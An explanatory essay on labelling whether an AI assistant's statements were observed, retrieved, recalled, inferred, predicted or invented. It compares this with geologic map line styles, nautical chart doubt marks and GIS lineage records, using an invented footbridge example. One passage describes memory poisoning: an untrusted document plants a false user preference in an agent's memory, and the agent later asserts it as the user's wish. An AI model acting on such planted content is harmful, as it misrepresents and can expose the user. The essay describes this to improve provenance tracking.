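# How AI systems can signal whether an output was observed, inferred or invented

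## The different grounds an assistant's statement can have

One short answer from an AI assistant such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini can combine a fact copied from a web page, a fact learned in training, a calculation, a forecast and an invented detail, all written in ordinary sentences that look alike. An origin label is a mark, word or link that shows the reader what a statement is based on. It differs from a confidence score, which shows how likely the statement is to be true.

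### How an assistant produces its text

An assistant runs on a language model, a large neural network that computes which word, or piece of a word, is likely to follow the text so far. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the computation until the answer is complete. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the stages in which developers make such a model. In pre-training, the network processes billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of its internal connections, called weights, whenever its output is wrong. In post-training, developers adjust the weights again, for instance by rewarding outputs that people prefer. Many recent models also write out intermediate reasoning before the answer.

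A model's weights don't store facts as a list with sources. Pre-training fits the model to the distribution of text, in which a sentence with a wrong date can be as typical as one with the right date. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong. They attribute this partly to how developers grade models. Most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so guessing raises a model's expected score.

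The even tone has a similar cause. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) reports a test of small, older models without post-training, including GPT-2. The models did not use significantly more hedges, words such as "perhaps" that weaken a statement, when questions went beyond their training data. The largest GPT-2 model's internal probabilities separated real from fabricated history quite clearly, but its wording did not reflect the difference. A model trained on encyclopedic text rarely hedged, just as encyclopedias rarely do. Today's assistants can hedge, but according to Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, they still often state errors in an authoritative tone.

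Developers then surround the model with other software. With retrieval, the system searches the web or a document collection and copies the passages it finds into the model's input. With tools, it runs a calculation or queries a database and adds the result to the input. With memory, it stores notes from earlier sessions and adds them when they seem relevant. The model computes each next word from its entire input and its weights together, so sentences that draw on a document are produced the same way as any others and have no distinct style.

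When a retrieved document overlaps with the training data, a model can write a sentence that matches the document while drawing on its weights, and the sentence is the same either way. *The Attribution Blind Spot* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) compares this problem with what psychologists call reality monitoring, in which people separate what they perceived from what they imagined, partly by the amount of sensory detail in the memory. The reader of an assistant's answer has no such clue. Supplying a document also doesn't guarantee that the model will keep to it. *MemoReason* (2026) reports a hint, short of statistical significance, that models answer from memorised knowledge when the document lacks the evidence and they ought to decline.

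Many answers involve no retrieved page. Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, analysed 171,264 conversations donated by 613 users. ChatGPT searched the web in 42,273 of 690,754 turns, about 6%, though the share was rising. On the same 1,000 prompts, GPT-5.3-chat searched for 140 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 825. Goodwin, in *One in five ChatGPT clicks go to Google*, reports a much higher search rate of 34.5% of ChatGPT queries, down from 46% in late 2024. That figure comes from US browsing data held by Semrush, the marketing firm that owns the site he writes for. The two samples differ in both the level and the direction of change, but in both of them most ChatGPT answers came without a search.

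### Six grounds

A statement in an answer can have one of these grounds:

- Observed: the content is present in what the system received in this session, such as a tool result, an image, a file or a web page.
- Retrieved: the content comes from a document that the system fetched or the user supplied. This is the commonest form of observed.
- Recalled: the model produces the content from what its weights absorbed in training, with no document in view. Research papers call such knowledge "parametric".
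- Inferred: the statement follows from other statements by reasoning or calculation.
- Predicted: the statement estimates something that nobody yet knows or has measured. It needs a stated confidence.
- Invented: the system produces a specific statement with neither a source nor adequate knowledge behind it. Papers also use "fabricated" or "hallucinated".

A system that reads a web page has observed only the page, not the flood or election it reports, though "observed" is easily read to cover both. *Stored Is Not Supported* (He and Yu, 2026) applies this distinction in its rules for AI agents with long-term memory. Under those rules, a message from a user or a third party can ground an "attributed report" but never a direct observation, which requires an approved capture path such as a sensor. The scheme in *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (Alpay and Alpay,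 2026) is stricter, treating even a record of the type "observation" as only somebody's attested report of having observed something.

The label can also be false. *MIRAGE* (2026) documents models that described images they had never been given, and these descriptions were not noticeably different from their descriptions of real images. Only checking what the system received would expose the error.

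Stored memories need particular care because an assistant can observe that a note is in its memory, but the note's content may have any ground. In an example from He and Yu, an agent reads an untrusted document claiming that its user prefers public disclosure, and the software condenses this into the user's profile. In a later session, the agent retrieves the summary and asserts that the user asked it to share the information publicly. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of the field, recommends that memory systems keep raw observations, extracted facts and inferred memories separate. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026), a study of ChatGPT's stored memories, graded them on a scale whose upper steps run from "directly stated" by the user through paraphrase to logical inference.

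"Recalled", meaning drawn from training, is the ground that existing schemes most often leave out. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) borrows its categories from Nyāya, a school of Indian philosophy, and sorts an agent's claims into direct tool output, inference, outside testimony, absence of results, and ungrounded. The protocol *Pramana* (2026) names measurement, citation, inference and analogy. *TRACER* (2026) requires at least one source for every sentence, with a passage copied exactly from a tool's output. Under rules like these, if a model correctly states from training that Paris is the capital of France, the statement has either no category or the same one as a fabrication.

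This may be acceptable for an agent that only reports tool results. For a general assistant, it leaves much of the output without a usable label, even when the assistant searches. Amani and colleagues found no matching page, cited or retrieved, for upwards of 15% to 20% of the claims in searched answers, and they suggest that these claims came from the weights. He and Yu do provide a type called "model prior", but they group it with hypotheses and unverified material and don't allow it to support an observation or a report. That is sensible for claims about what a user said or agreed to, which is their subject, but it would be too strict for well-established facts such as the boiling point of water.

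Models store many facts that they cannot reliably recall. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. The strongest models could supply 95–98% of the facts when given the original text leading up to each one, but failed on 25–33% when asked about them in varied questions without intermediate reasoning. A model may therefore guess at a fact its weights contain, and the guess is still invented, because the model did not draw on the stored fact. The researchers also found cases in which a model, after reasoning, answered correctly about a fact it apparently had not stored. It may have inferred the answer from other facts or made an educated guess, so even in a laboratory it is sometimes hard to tell whether an answer was recalled, inferred or invented.

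### A worked example

In this invented example, a resident asks an assistant about a closed footbridge. The assistant fetches the council's notice and replies with five sentences.

| Sentence in the answer | Ground | What lies behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Tanner's Reach footbridge closed on 3 March 2026. | Retrieved | The council's notice gives this date. |
| It dates from 1932. | Recalled | The notice gives no year; the model produced it from training. |
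| It was therefore about 94 years old when it closed. | Inferred | 2026 minus 1932. |
| It should reopen by summer. | Predicted | An estimate from how long such repairs tend to take. |
| In 2019 the engineers Pell Orchard found corrosion in its main beams. | Invented | No page and no adequate knowledge; the sentence merely fits the usual story of a bridge closure. |

The arithmetic in the third sentence is sound ("about" covers the possibility that the bridge opened late in 1932 and was still 93), but its premises are not equally reliable. The year of closure comes from the council's notice, and the year of construction comes from the model's weights. If the first is right with probability 0.99 and the second with probability 0.8, the chance that both are right is at most 0.8, and about 0.79 if the errors are independent. Unless two errors happen to cancel, the age is therefore no more reliable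 than the recalled year. A link to the notice after this sentence would imply that the notice supports the age, when it supports only the year of closure. The label "inferred" is therefore of limited use unless the reader can also see the premises, which requires a record of the sources and steps behind the statement, known as its lineage.

The same sentence can have different grounds, depending on how the assistant arrived at it. If the notice had mentioned 1932, the assistant could have retrieved the second sentence from it, with the wording unchanged. If the notice had announced a reopening by summer, the fourth sentence would be a retrieved report of the council's forecast, and it would help the reader to know that the forecast was the council's.

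The genuine material around the fifth sentence may make confident fabrication more likely. In an experiment with questions that needed several linked facts, *Anchored Confabulation* (2026) found that confident fabrication peaked when the model had both retrieved passages and one confirmed fact out of the several it needed. Without the passages, the single confirmed fact slightly reduced fabrication. An answer that contains a real notice and a real date resembles the condition in which fabrication peaked.

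### Origin, truth and authorship

A correct origin label shows where a statement came from but not whether it is true. The footbridge example includes both true and false statements of each origin.

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved | The notice gives 3 March, and the bridge closed that day. | The notice contains a misprint; the bridge closed on 5 March. |
| Invented | By luck, a firm of that name did find corrosion in 2019. | No such inspection took place. |

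An invented answer is more likely to be right by luck when there are fewer possible answers. A guessed birthday is usually wrong because, as Kalai and colleagues point out, there are 364 wrong dates for each right one. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), chatbots with web search switched off still answered 51–61% of questions about recent news correctly. Each question had five options, so random guessing would get 20% right, and according to the study, some of the correct answers may have been lucky guesses.

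The word "hallucination" blurs this distinction. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, report that research on summaries used it for content that the source text did not support, even if the content was correct, while later work mostly uses it for fluent statements that are factually wrong. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) makes incorrectness the most basic condition. Yona and colleagues propose a narrower sense, an error delivered without appropriate qualification. "Invented" differs from all of these because it depends on what the system based the statement on when producing it. Showing that the corrosion story is false does not establish that the system invented it, because the same falsehood could have come from a bad web page.

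Security measures can show that a record is authentic, but Alpay and Alpay prove that authenticity does not imply truth. Their proof compares two worlds with identical signed records. A recorded statement is true in one world and false in the other because the signer made a mistake. A verifier that has only the records must return the same result in both worlds, so it cannot be right in both. He and Yu add that a lack of support does not make a claim false. *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (2026), which attaches labels to AI output, includes a similar caveat about its labels.

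A claim's origin is still some guide to its truth on average. Amani and colleagues scored the factual accuracy of claims on a scale up to 5. In answers ChatGPT wrote using search, claims supported by the citation beside them averaged 3.47, and claims not supported by any page averaged 2.84. That is a reason to check the unsupported claims first, but it doesn't establish whether any particular one is true.

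Labels that identify content as AI-generated don't show whether each statement in it was observed, inferred or invented. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) reviews the main labeling techniques, which are watermarks and the C2PA standard. Watermarks put a statistical pattern into generated text that software can detect, and C2PA attaches a cryptographic record of origin to media files. A watermark on the footbridge answer would mark all five sentences the same way, because a model wrote them all.

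### Two tests for a label

A system must be able to label the ground of a statement correctly. If the model that wrote the statement also writes the label, the label is more generated text and may be invented too. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) therefore recommends binding each claim to structured data that software can check independently. This is feasible for some grounds. For example, a program can test whether a quoted passage occurs in a document. *K-Dense BYOK* (2026), a research assistant that records which step of an analysis touched which file, labels a link "observed" when a tool names the file it works on. It can't see directly which files a script touches, so it compares the folder before and after the run, and downgrades the link to "inferred" if a neighbouring step could account for the change. Models that label their own reasoning have more trouble. *Pramana*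 (2026), a fine-tuning study that shares its name with the protocol, lists citing inferred facts as "observed" among the common errors. Recalled and invented statements are even harder to tell apart, because there is no document to check either against.

Second, the reader must understand the label and act on it. Łajewska and Balog (2026), in *Trust Me on This*, showed 21 crowd workers pairs of answers, one better founded than the other, and asked which they trusted more. The workers then saw the same pairs with truthful notes, for example that a response had "no traceable origin". They chose the better answer in 84 of 300 comparisons without the notes and in 165 with them. Notes on origin accounted for most of the increase, though a third of the comparisons used notes about missing aspects of the topic. In the other 135 comparisons, the workers did not choose the better answer even with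 the notes. Their comments partly explain why. They liked clear and practical advice whatever its basis, and on questions of opinion several saw no need for sources.

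## How maps mark what was seen, inferred or doubtful

Mapmakers were labeling the evidence for what they drew long before computers. A geologist mapping a fault, a surface along which rock has broken and shifted, can usually see it in only a few places because soil, trees or water cover the rest. She infers its course between those places and draws the whole fault as a line. Sea charts also mix evidence of differing reliability, since one chart can combine depths from modern and very old surveys.

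### Line styles on geologic maps

In 1888 John Wesley Powell, director of the US Geological Survey (USGS), instructed his staff to draw faults with "somewhat heavy full lines" where they had "actually traced" them and with similar broken lines where they had not. The Federal Geographic Data Committee's *FGDC Digital Cartographic Standard for Geologic Map Symbolization* (2006), the US federal standard for such maps, quotes this instruction in its history of the convention. Powell's lines were origin labels that showed whether a geologist had traced the fault, but not how accurate the result was.

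W.H. Bradley, the Survey's chief geologist, extended the system in a 1956 memo. Solid lines marked accurately located features, long dashes approximately located ones, short dashes "indefinite or inferred" ones, and dots those concealed by other material. This mixed two kinds of information, because long dashes described accuracy while short dashes could describe how the geologist had arrived at the line. Bradley also assured his staff that a map with many dashed lines was not a worse map if readers could tell how accurate each location was.

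In *Field Description of the Scientific and Locational Accuracy of Geologic Features*, Soller, Lindquist and Matti (2002) of the USGS looked through the explanations printed on geologic maps from the previous 30 years. They found that the meaning of a solid line between two rock units varied widely, depending on the terrain, the mapper's preferences, and the time and money available. Their review was "an informal perusal", so it shows that the meaning varied but not how often. They also found that words such as "probable" and "inferred" often left it unclear whether the geologist doubted what a feature was, where it was, or both.

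The 2006 standard deals with this by asking separate questions about each feature:

- Identity: does the evidence support the stated nature of the feature, for instance that it is a fault and not a contact (an ordinary boundary between two rock units)? The geologist answers "certain" or "questionable".
- Existence: does the evidence support the presence of a feature that nobody can see? The answers are again "certain" or "questionable".
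- Locatability: can the geologist see the feature in the field? It is "observable", "inferred" if vegetation or thin soil hides it and she locates it indirectly, or "concealed" if it lies under another mapped rock unit, water or ice.
- Positioning: how confidently can she plot it on the map? She states a distance on the ground, called the zone of confidence, and records whether the feature is within that distance of the plotted line or may not be.

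A geologist can be sure of one thing about a feature and unsure of another. At a clean rock face, she may know exactly where a surface is without knowing whether it is a fault. If she sees a contact on both shores of a lake, she may be certain that it continues under the water but unable to say where.

The same questions can be asked about a sentence from the footbridge answer, "It dates from 1932", which the assistant produced from training.

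| Question | Answers on a geologic map | Applied to "It dates from 1932" |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Certain or questionable | Is 1932 the year the bridge opened, or the year of a later rebuilding? |
| Existence | Certain or questionable | Did anyone build it at all? Somebody must have, since the bridge is there. |
| Locatability | Observable, inferred or concealed | Does the year appear in anything the assistant received? It does not; the council's notice gives no year. |
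| Positioning | Within the zone of confidence, or possibly outside it | Is the year right to within one year, or only to within ten? |

The resident could not tell from the hedged version, "It probably dates from 1932", which of these is in doubt. Existence is the main problem for the claim that engineers found corrosion in 2019, because there may have been no inspection, but it is not a problem for the 1932 sentence. The geologic terms also don't cover recall. "Inferred" is the closest, but the assistant did not derive the year from anything in front of it.

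Geologists can be certain that a boundary between two rock units exists without knowing exactly where it runs, much as we can be certain that the bridge was built. *Explanations of Select Fields* reprints part of GeMS, the 2020 USGS standard for geologic map databases. According to that text, geologists rarely map a contact (a boundary of this kind) whose existence is uncertain, because two different rock units must have some boundary between them. The contact's existence is inferred, but it is not in doubt. Likewise, an "inferred" label on an assistant's statement should not automatically suggest doubt.

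### What the line leaves out

The database can hold 16 combinations of the four answers, but the printed map has only eight line styles to show them. Under the 2006 standard, the solid, long-dashed, short-dashed and dotted styles describe location, and a question mark on the line means that either identity or existence is in doubt. Readers have to consult the database to learn which one the geologist doubts.

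The wording changed little between the 2002 draft that Soller and his colleagues published and the approved standard. Both define identity the same way. The draft described positioning as the "relative degree of accuracy" with which a geologist plots a feature. The standard changed this to the "degree of confidence", which makes it explicitly a matter of the geologist's judgment. The standard also calls the zone of confidence a "roughly defined" distance and adds a note that a feature that "may not be" within the zone is not necessarily outside it. Neither version gives a percentage for the zone, so nobody can check its calibration as they could for a forecast with a stated probability.

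The standard also leaves the size of the zone to each project. Bradley had tried a uniform tolerance of 1/25 inch on the map, or about 24 metres on the ground at 1:24,000 scale. Few geologists adopted it, partly because a limit that suits bare mountains is impractical in a valley full of soil and vegetation.

If a feature has no qualifier on a map or in its database, its identity and existence are assumed to be certain and its location accurate. An unmarked solid line is therefore a strong claim, even if the geologist never considered how certain the feature was. To reduce the risk of unintended claims, GeMS includes the value "unspecified" for people who digitise an old map and can't tell how sure its author was. Reviewers should question that value in new mapping. AI answers need a similar distinction, because the system may not have checked an unlabelled sentence.

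GeMS keeps identity and existence separate, although its designers considered merging them. It replaces the 2006 scheme for location with a single distance in metres. The designers argued that this was simpler, depended less on the scale at which someone views the map, and recorded how uncertain a poorly located feature was, which the older scheme did not. A separate field still shows whether a line is concealed.

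The single number loses some information about a feature's origin. In GeMS's examples, 5 metres suits both a well-defined feature that a geologist located in the field by GPS and one located from detailed elevation data or aerial photographs. A user who sees "5" knows how far off the line may be but not whether anyone went there. To find that out, the user needs the feature's lineage, a record of where it came from, which GeMS keeps separate from the accuracy estimate. USGS requires such records partly because most geologic map data are their authors' interpretations.

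### Marks for doubtful dangers at sea

The International Hydrographic Organization (IHO), through which national charting offices agree on common rules, has abbreviations for dangers that no survey has settled, listed in its *Existence Doubtful Definition/Guidance* (2018). PA, "position approximate", means that nobody has fixed the position accurately or that the object moves. PD, "position doubtful", means that ships have reported the object in various places, none of them confirmed. SD, "sounding doubtful", means that the position of a rock or shoal is not in doubt, but the water over it may be shallower than the chart shows.

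"Rep", for "reported", is closer to an origin label. It means somebody has reported a danger but no survey has confirmed it. The year of the report can follow in brackets, as in "Rep (1973)". Older reports are more doubtful, especially in busy waters, where other ships have had many chances to confirm them.

The remaining mark, ED or "existence doubtful", caused a long argument because it was defined in almost the same way as "Rep". In IHO's *Existence Doubtful (ED)* (2014), the chairman of the working group on chart rules proposed dropping it. Rob Heeley of NOAA, the US agency that charts American waters, had explained the difference with two imaginary wrecks. If a naval ship reported a sunken wreck, he would mark it "Rep", since he had no reason to disbelieve the crew. If large ships kept passing over a charted wreck supposedly two metres below the surface, he would mark it ED, because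 he doubted it was there but couldn't prove it wasn't.

Heeley feared that if chartmakers used ED ("existence doubtful") for any unconfirmed report, a cruise-ship captain might conclude that the charting office thought the danger improbable, ignore the warning and hit a real rock. The chairman of the International Hydrographic Organization's data quality group thought this unlikely, because he could not imagine a captain choosing to cross a possible danger, however it was marked. He therefore saw no use for ED.

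According to the 2014 paper, a charting office can either judge how probable a reported danger is or state that the danger is only a report and let the mariner judge. Designers of AI labels face the same choice. They can label a statement "recalled from training" and let the reader judge its reliability, or judge it themselves and label it "unreliable". The reader may know the subject better than the system does, but may not know how often recalled dates are wrong.

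The working group kept both marks and eventually separated their meanings. IHO's *Report of the Nautical Cartography Working group (NCWG)* (2020) gives the new wording for ED, which covers a danger already on the chart whose existence "has come into question" but which nobody has adequately disproved. Under the US proposal behind this change, "Rep" is for a new danger that nobody has confirmed yet. Both marks now depend on the evidence the office has received, so two chartmakers with the same files should be more likely to choose the same mark.

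### Source diagrams and confidence zones

Charts also need to show how well whole areas were surveyed. The IHO's chart rulebook, *S-4* (2021), includes a caution for small-scale charts that printed soundings may look denser than they really are and that survey lines may be miles apart.

One remedy is a source diagram, a small inset map on a paper chart that shows which survey covered which area. It gives the year, the surveying authority, the scale and sometimes the method. The mariner has to work out from these details how reliable the charted depths are.

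The alternative is to grade the result. A zone of confidence combines the accuracy of positions and depths with how thoroughly surveyors searched the seabed. The grades below come from IHO's *Summary Report on a Survey by the Data Quality Working Group* (2012). The depth tolerance is calculated for a charted depth of 20 metres.

| Zone | Position | Depth | Depth tolerance at 20 m | Search of the seabed |
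|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | ±5 m plus 5% of depth | ±0.5 m plus 1% of depth | ±0.7 m | Full; significant features detected and measured |
| A2 | ±20 m | ±1 m plus 2% of depth | ±1.4 m | Full; significant features detected and measured |
| B | ±50 m | ±1 m plus 2% of depth | ±1.4 m | Not full; uncharted hazards may exist but are not expected |
| C | ±500 m | ±2 m plus 5% of depth | ±3 m | Not full; depth anomalies may be expected |
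| D | Worse than C | Worse than C | Worse than ±3 m | Not full; large depth anomalies may be expected |
| U | Unassessed | Unassessed | Unassessed | Unassessed |

The grade matters to a ship that needs 18 metres of water. Where the chart shows 20 metres, the true depth could, within the tolerance, be as little as 18.6 metres in zone B or 17 metres in zone C. Zones A2 and B have the same depth tolerance, but in zone B the surveyors may have missed a rock. An assistant's summary of a document can similarly misstate what it includes or leave out something important.

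Someone at a charting office interprets a survey's date and method to assign a grade, so the mariner doesn't have to. According to the IHO's report, earlier research found that national offices differed significantly in how they graded old surveys. A ship crossing an ocean may therefore pass through several areas that have the same grade but surveys of different quality.

### How mariners used the marks

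In 2011 the IHO's data quality group sent a questionnaire to learn whether mariners understood and used all this. More than 600 people replied, and the analysis covers 574 of them. Most (421) reported more than ten years of navigation experience.

Among users of electronic charts, 149 of 193 (77%) did not use the display of confidence zones. Use was much higher on paper charts. Of the respondents whose charts had a source diagram, 296 of 405 (73%) said they used it, and 82 of 109 (75%) said they used a printed zone diagram.

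The printed and electronic zones grade quality in the same way, so the grading system alone can't explain the gap. The IHO group concluded that mariners disliked the digital version. One possible reason is that they have to switch on the electronic display, while a printed diagram is always on the sheet, but the survey didn't test this. The gap may also be smaller than it looks. Only people who said their paper charts had a diagram were asked whether they used it, and those who ignore such diagrams may be less likely to know they have one. All the figures are also self-reported.

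When respondents who did not use the paper diagrams were given a list of reasons, they most often chose that they had travelled the same route many times. Among the reasons they wrote in themselves, the most common was "I trust that the charts are correct", followed by reliance on pilots' local knowledge. Familiarity with a route is some evidence that it is safe. Trust in the chart is a weaker reason for skipping the diagram, because the diagram is meant to show which parts of the chart deserve less trust.

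On the questionnaire, respondents also had to say whether they understood each mark and, if so, explain it. Because of an oversight, a single yes-or-no question covered PA, PD, ED, SD and "Rep'd (1999)", and 62% said yes. Of these, 98% correctly explained PA, 90% PD, 82% ED, 79% SD and only 36% "Rep'd (1999)".

That last figure depends on a strict marking rule, and the IHO acknowledges that the marking was subjective. An explanation of "Rep'd (1999)" counted as wrong if it left out "but not confirmed". A mariner who wrote that somebody had reported the danger in 1999 would have failed, but might still keep well away from it, so the low score doesn't show that 64% would steer dangerously.

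The missing condition still matters, because an unconfirmed report usually comes from a poorly surveyed area that may contain other undiscovered shoals. A mariner who avoids the reported rock without understanding this may feel too safe in the water around it. Users of an assistant could similarly misunderstand the label "retrieved". They might correctly explain that the statement came from a web page, but not realise that nobody had checked whether the page was right.

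Nearly everyone who said they understood the short notes in ordinary words explained them correctly: 100% for "Works in progress", 98% for "Dredged to" and 94% for "Unsurveyed". Only 36% correctly explained a depth in upright type, which also marks data quality, and people commonly thought it meant that the depth was in a different unit. Familiar words don't fully explain the difference, since 91% correctly explained the symbol for sandwaves.

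Electronic charts also store details about data quality under six-letter codes such as QUASOU and TECSOU. For each of the ten codes in the survey, at most 43% of respondents said they understood it. Two-thirds of those who answered a question about training said they had not had enough training on data quality.

The data quality group responded much as the geologists had, by splitting up the combined grade. It recommended that S-101, the next standard for electronic charts, separately record position error, depth error, detected features and seabed coverage. Hydro International's *Safe Navigation with Uncertain Hydrographic Data* likewise reports that mariners neither understood the combined grade well nor liked it.

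IHO's *QoBD Remodelling* (2021) still recommended adding the old grade to S-101, so that ships using old and new electronic charts together would have a consistent display. Working text in IHO's *Quality of Bathymetric Data Temporal Variation* (2024) provides for both an overall assessment of quality and separate values for horizontal and vertical uncertainty. The separate values help a navigator work out a safe depth, while an overall grade is easier to show across a whole chart.

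### Where the comparison with maps breaks down

Charts have also included places that do not exist. One of them, Sandy Island, made the news in 2012, and the IHO paper on doubtful dangers quotes a suggestion that the supposed island was probably floating volcanic debris. The IHO now warns chartmakers in its rules that reports of islands in unexpected places may come from sightings of such debris, and that satellite images may allow them to remove doubtful features with confidence.

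If that explanation is right, somebody saw something, misinterpreted it and reported it, so Sandy Island was a mistake rather than an invention, and the mark "Rep" would have been accurate. The IHO's marks for doubtful dangers are meant for chartmakers who have at least a report or an old chart to work from, so none of them means "invented". A language model can produce the sentence about corrosion in the footbridge without any such source, so labels for AI answers need a category for invention.

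Geologic labels also depend on what the mapper knows about her own work. The Federal Geographic Data Committee illustrates its categories with thoughts a geologist might have, such as "I can clearly see this contact in outcrop". She may be wrong about the rock, but she knows whether she walked along the line, and she can check her field notes if she forgets.

An assistant's software can keep something like field notes by logging which pages it fetched and which calculations it ran. That log can't show whether the model learned the year 1932 in training or made it up. Researchers would have to test models to find out whether they can tell the difference themselves, because mapmaking provides no evidence about that.

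## Lineage: the record of how a statement was made

Geologists keep field notes because the finished map can't show how they arrived at every line. By the early 1980s, agencies were copying maps into computers, but the records of how they had compiled those maps often stayed in office manuals. In a small county office, sometimes only one employee knew this history, and it was lost when that person retired. Chrisman, in *The Role of Quality Information in the Long-Term Functioning* (1983), argued that a geographic database must store how people came to know its facts as well as the facts. Numbers in a database, he wrote, create "an illusion of accuracy". He wanted producers to supply a lineage report, which traces the work from the source material through each intermediate process to the finished product.

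Printed maps sometimes had a short version of such a report. Chrisman reproduces the note from a US Army map of Sumatra, compiled in 1955 from sheets and charts dating from 1918 to 1951. In it, the army advises caution about the classification of roads and lists the reliability of the vegetation information as "undetermined". One note was enough because the army compiled the sheet only once. A database of land parcels, like the one Houston was building, receives scattered corrections for decades, each with its own source, so it eventually needs a separate lineage for each element. An assistant's answer likewise needs one for each sentence.

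### Truth in labelling and fitness for use

Chrisman also chaired the data quality group of the National Committee for Digital Cartographic Data Standards, which was drafting a US standard. The committee (1985) proposed that all digital map data come with a quality report in five parts: lineage, positional accuracy, attribute accuracy (whether a feature has the right name or class), logical consistency and completeness.

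The committee set no minimum accuracy because people used map data for too many different purposes. Under its approach, which it called "truth in labelling", the producer describes the data truthfully and users decide whether the data are fit for their purpose. The supporting papers acknowledge that even a very inaccurate database would comply if its report admitted the inaccuracy, and that users had to do much of the work of judging the data. A producer could also state that a source was unknown.

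A truthful label for the sentence "It dates from 1932" in the footbridge answer would be "recalled from training, original source unknown". Someone writing a pub quiz might accept that, but an engineer estimating metal fatigue should look the year up. The assistant's developer can't set one threshold that suits both. Servigne, Lesage and Libourel point out in *Quality components and metadata* that map data are expensive and therefore stay in use for a long time, often for purposes the producer did not foresee. An assistant's answer can also end up in a report or another system's memory, where new readers need the label even more than the person who asked the question.

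The 1985 rules for lineage required producers to describe their sources, the dates of those sources and every transformation of the data. The date had to be the one on which the information matched conditions on the ground, and producers could use a publication date only if they identified it as one. If a file merged several sources, producers had to identify the source of each element with a code on the element or an overlay. The US Forest Service's *Data Quality Information* quotes nearly identical rules from a later federal standard and lists lineage as mandatory.

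The rule about dates is useful for assistants too. When an assistant cites a council's notice about a bridge closure, it can report when the notice was published, when the bridge closed and when it fetched the page. If it gives only the date it fetched the page, old information may look current.

Lineage does not guarantee accuracy. The committee noted that comparing data with their source can reveal copying errors but not errors in the source itself, such as a misprint in the council's notice.

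### Linking sources, steps and results

Lineage reports were usually running text, according to Servigne and colleagues. They were also hardest to compile for data that had passed through many processes, which is when users most needed them. Lanter (1990), in *Lineage in GIS*, designed a structure that software could fill in as the work proceeded. (A GIS is a geographic information system, the software that stores and combines map data.)

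In Lanter's example, pesticides leak from one lot and may spread 130 feet through the ground, and an analyst wants to know which neighbouring lots are at risk. She starts with a map of lots and a map of the aquifer, the underground layer that holds water. One command selects the leaking lot, and another draws a 130-foot zone around it. A third finds where this zone overlaps the aquifer, and a fourth finds the lots above the overlap. Each command produces a new map layer, which Lanter's program links to the layers it came from.

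For an original source, the program stores the date, the responsible agency, the scale and the accuracy. For a derived layer, it stores the command and its settings. For a final product, it adds the intended use and the person responsible. Every command passes through the program on its way to the mapping software, so users don't have to write down the transformations, but they still have to type in the description of each source.

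Lanter pointed out that an ordinary log file lists commands in order but doesn't connect them to particular layers, so someone may have to read many pages to work out how a map was made. An AI agent's log has the same weakness if it lists 40 searches without showing which ones a given sentence depends on.

ISO 19115, the international standard for describing geographic data, uses a similar model of sources and process steps. NASA's guide to it recommends an extension, ISO 19115-2, which adds the outputs of each step and information about the algorithm. The output of one step can then be the input of the next. The footbridge answer looks like this in that form:

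| Step | Input | Process | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The council's web page | The software fetches the page | A copy of the notice |
| 2 | The copy of the notice | The model restates the date | "closed on 3 March 2026" |
| 3 | The model's weights | The model recalls a year | "dates from 1932" |
| 4 | The outputs of steps 2 and 3 | Subtraction | "about 94 years old when it closed" |
| 5 | The output of step 2 and the model's weights | The model estimates how long repairs take | "should reopen by summer" |
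| 6 | The model's weights | The model makes up an inspection | "found corrosion in its main beams" |

I made up this example, so the table can show what happened at each step. For a real answer, the software could fill in only the first row with certainty. For the other rows, it would have a record of the text the model received and produced, but not of the process in between. Steps 3 and 6, a recollection and an invention, would look the same in its records.

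Someone who doubts the bridge's age can follow the links between steps back to the notice and the recalled year. If the council's archive then shows that the bridge opened in 1923, the software can follow the links forward and flag the age for correction to about 103.

Links also help avoid counting the same evidence twice. Alpay and Alpay define a record's roots as the original records it descends from. A record without parents is its own root. If five news sites repeat the council's notice, their reports all have the notice as their root, so the assistant has one source for the closing date rather than five. The method fails if a link is missing, because a site that doesn't credit the notice will look like an independent source.

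### What software can record without asking the model

The software that carries out a model's tool calls can save the search terms, the page address, the time and the returned text. Saving the text matters because the page may change later. If the model sends "2026 minus 1932" to a calculator, the software can also record the calculation in step 4.

Software can also control quotation. *When Copying Is Hard* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could reproduce passages from contracts, scientific papers and code, as well as random sequences. The models sometimes replaced a word with a plausible alternative or continued past the end of the passage. The paper's add-on, CopyGen, detects when the output has started to match the source, proposes a longer stretch of the source and accepts it only as far as the model's adjusted probability for that text stays high enough. On three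 small models, this raised the rate of exact copies by about 35% in relative terms. Some errors remained, partly because CopyGen still relies on the model's probabilities.

It is safer to let the model choose a passage and have software print it. *A Unifying Scheme for Extractive Content Selection Tasks* (2025) describes a common way to do this, in which software numbers the sentences of a document and the model returns only the numbers. This doesn't work for passages that begin or end mid-sentence, so for those the researchers let the model copy the text and then use software to find the closest match in the source. *ACL-Verbatim* (2026), a question-answering system for research, tells the model to extract exact passages and to return an empty list for any document with nothing relevant.

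Quotations are quicker to check than other text. In *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024) had GPT-4 answer questions with word-for-word quotations, which software matched to the sources. GPT-4 then rewrote these answers as paraphrases, more concise versions, and freer versions with added information. Across the systems in the study, people took up to three times as long to verify cited information when answers were further from the sources' wording. They only had to check that an exact quotation was not out of context, but for a paraphrase they also had to check the rewriting.

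Checking was quicker with quotations, but people rated the freer answers as much as 200% more useful. An exact quotation can also mislead. If the notice read "The bridge will reopen by summer if the council approves the funding", an assistant could accurately quote the first six words and leave out the condition.

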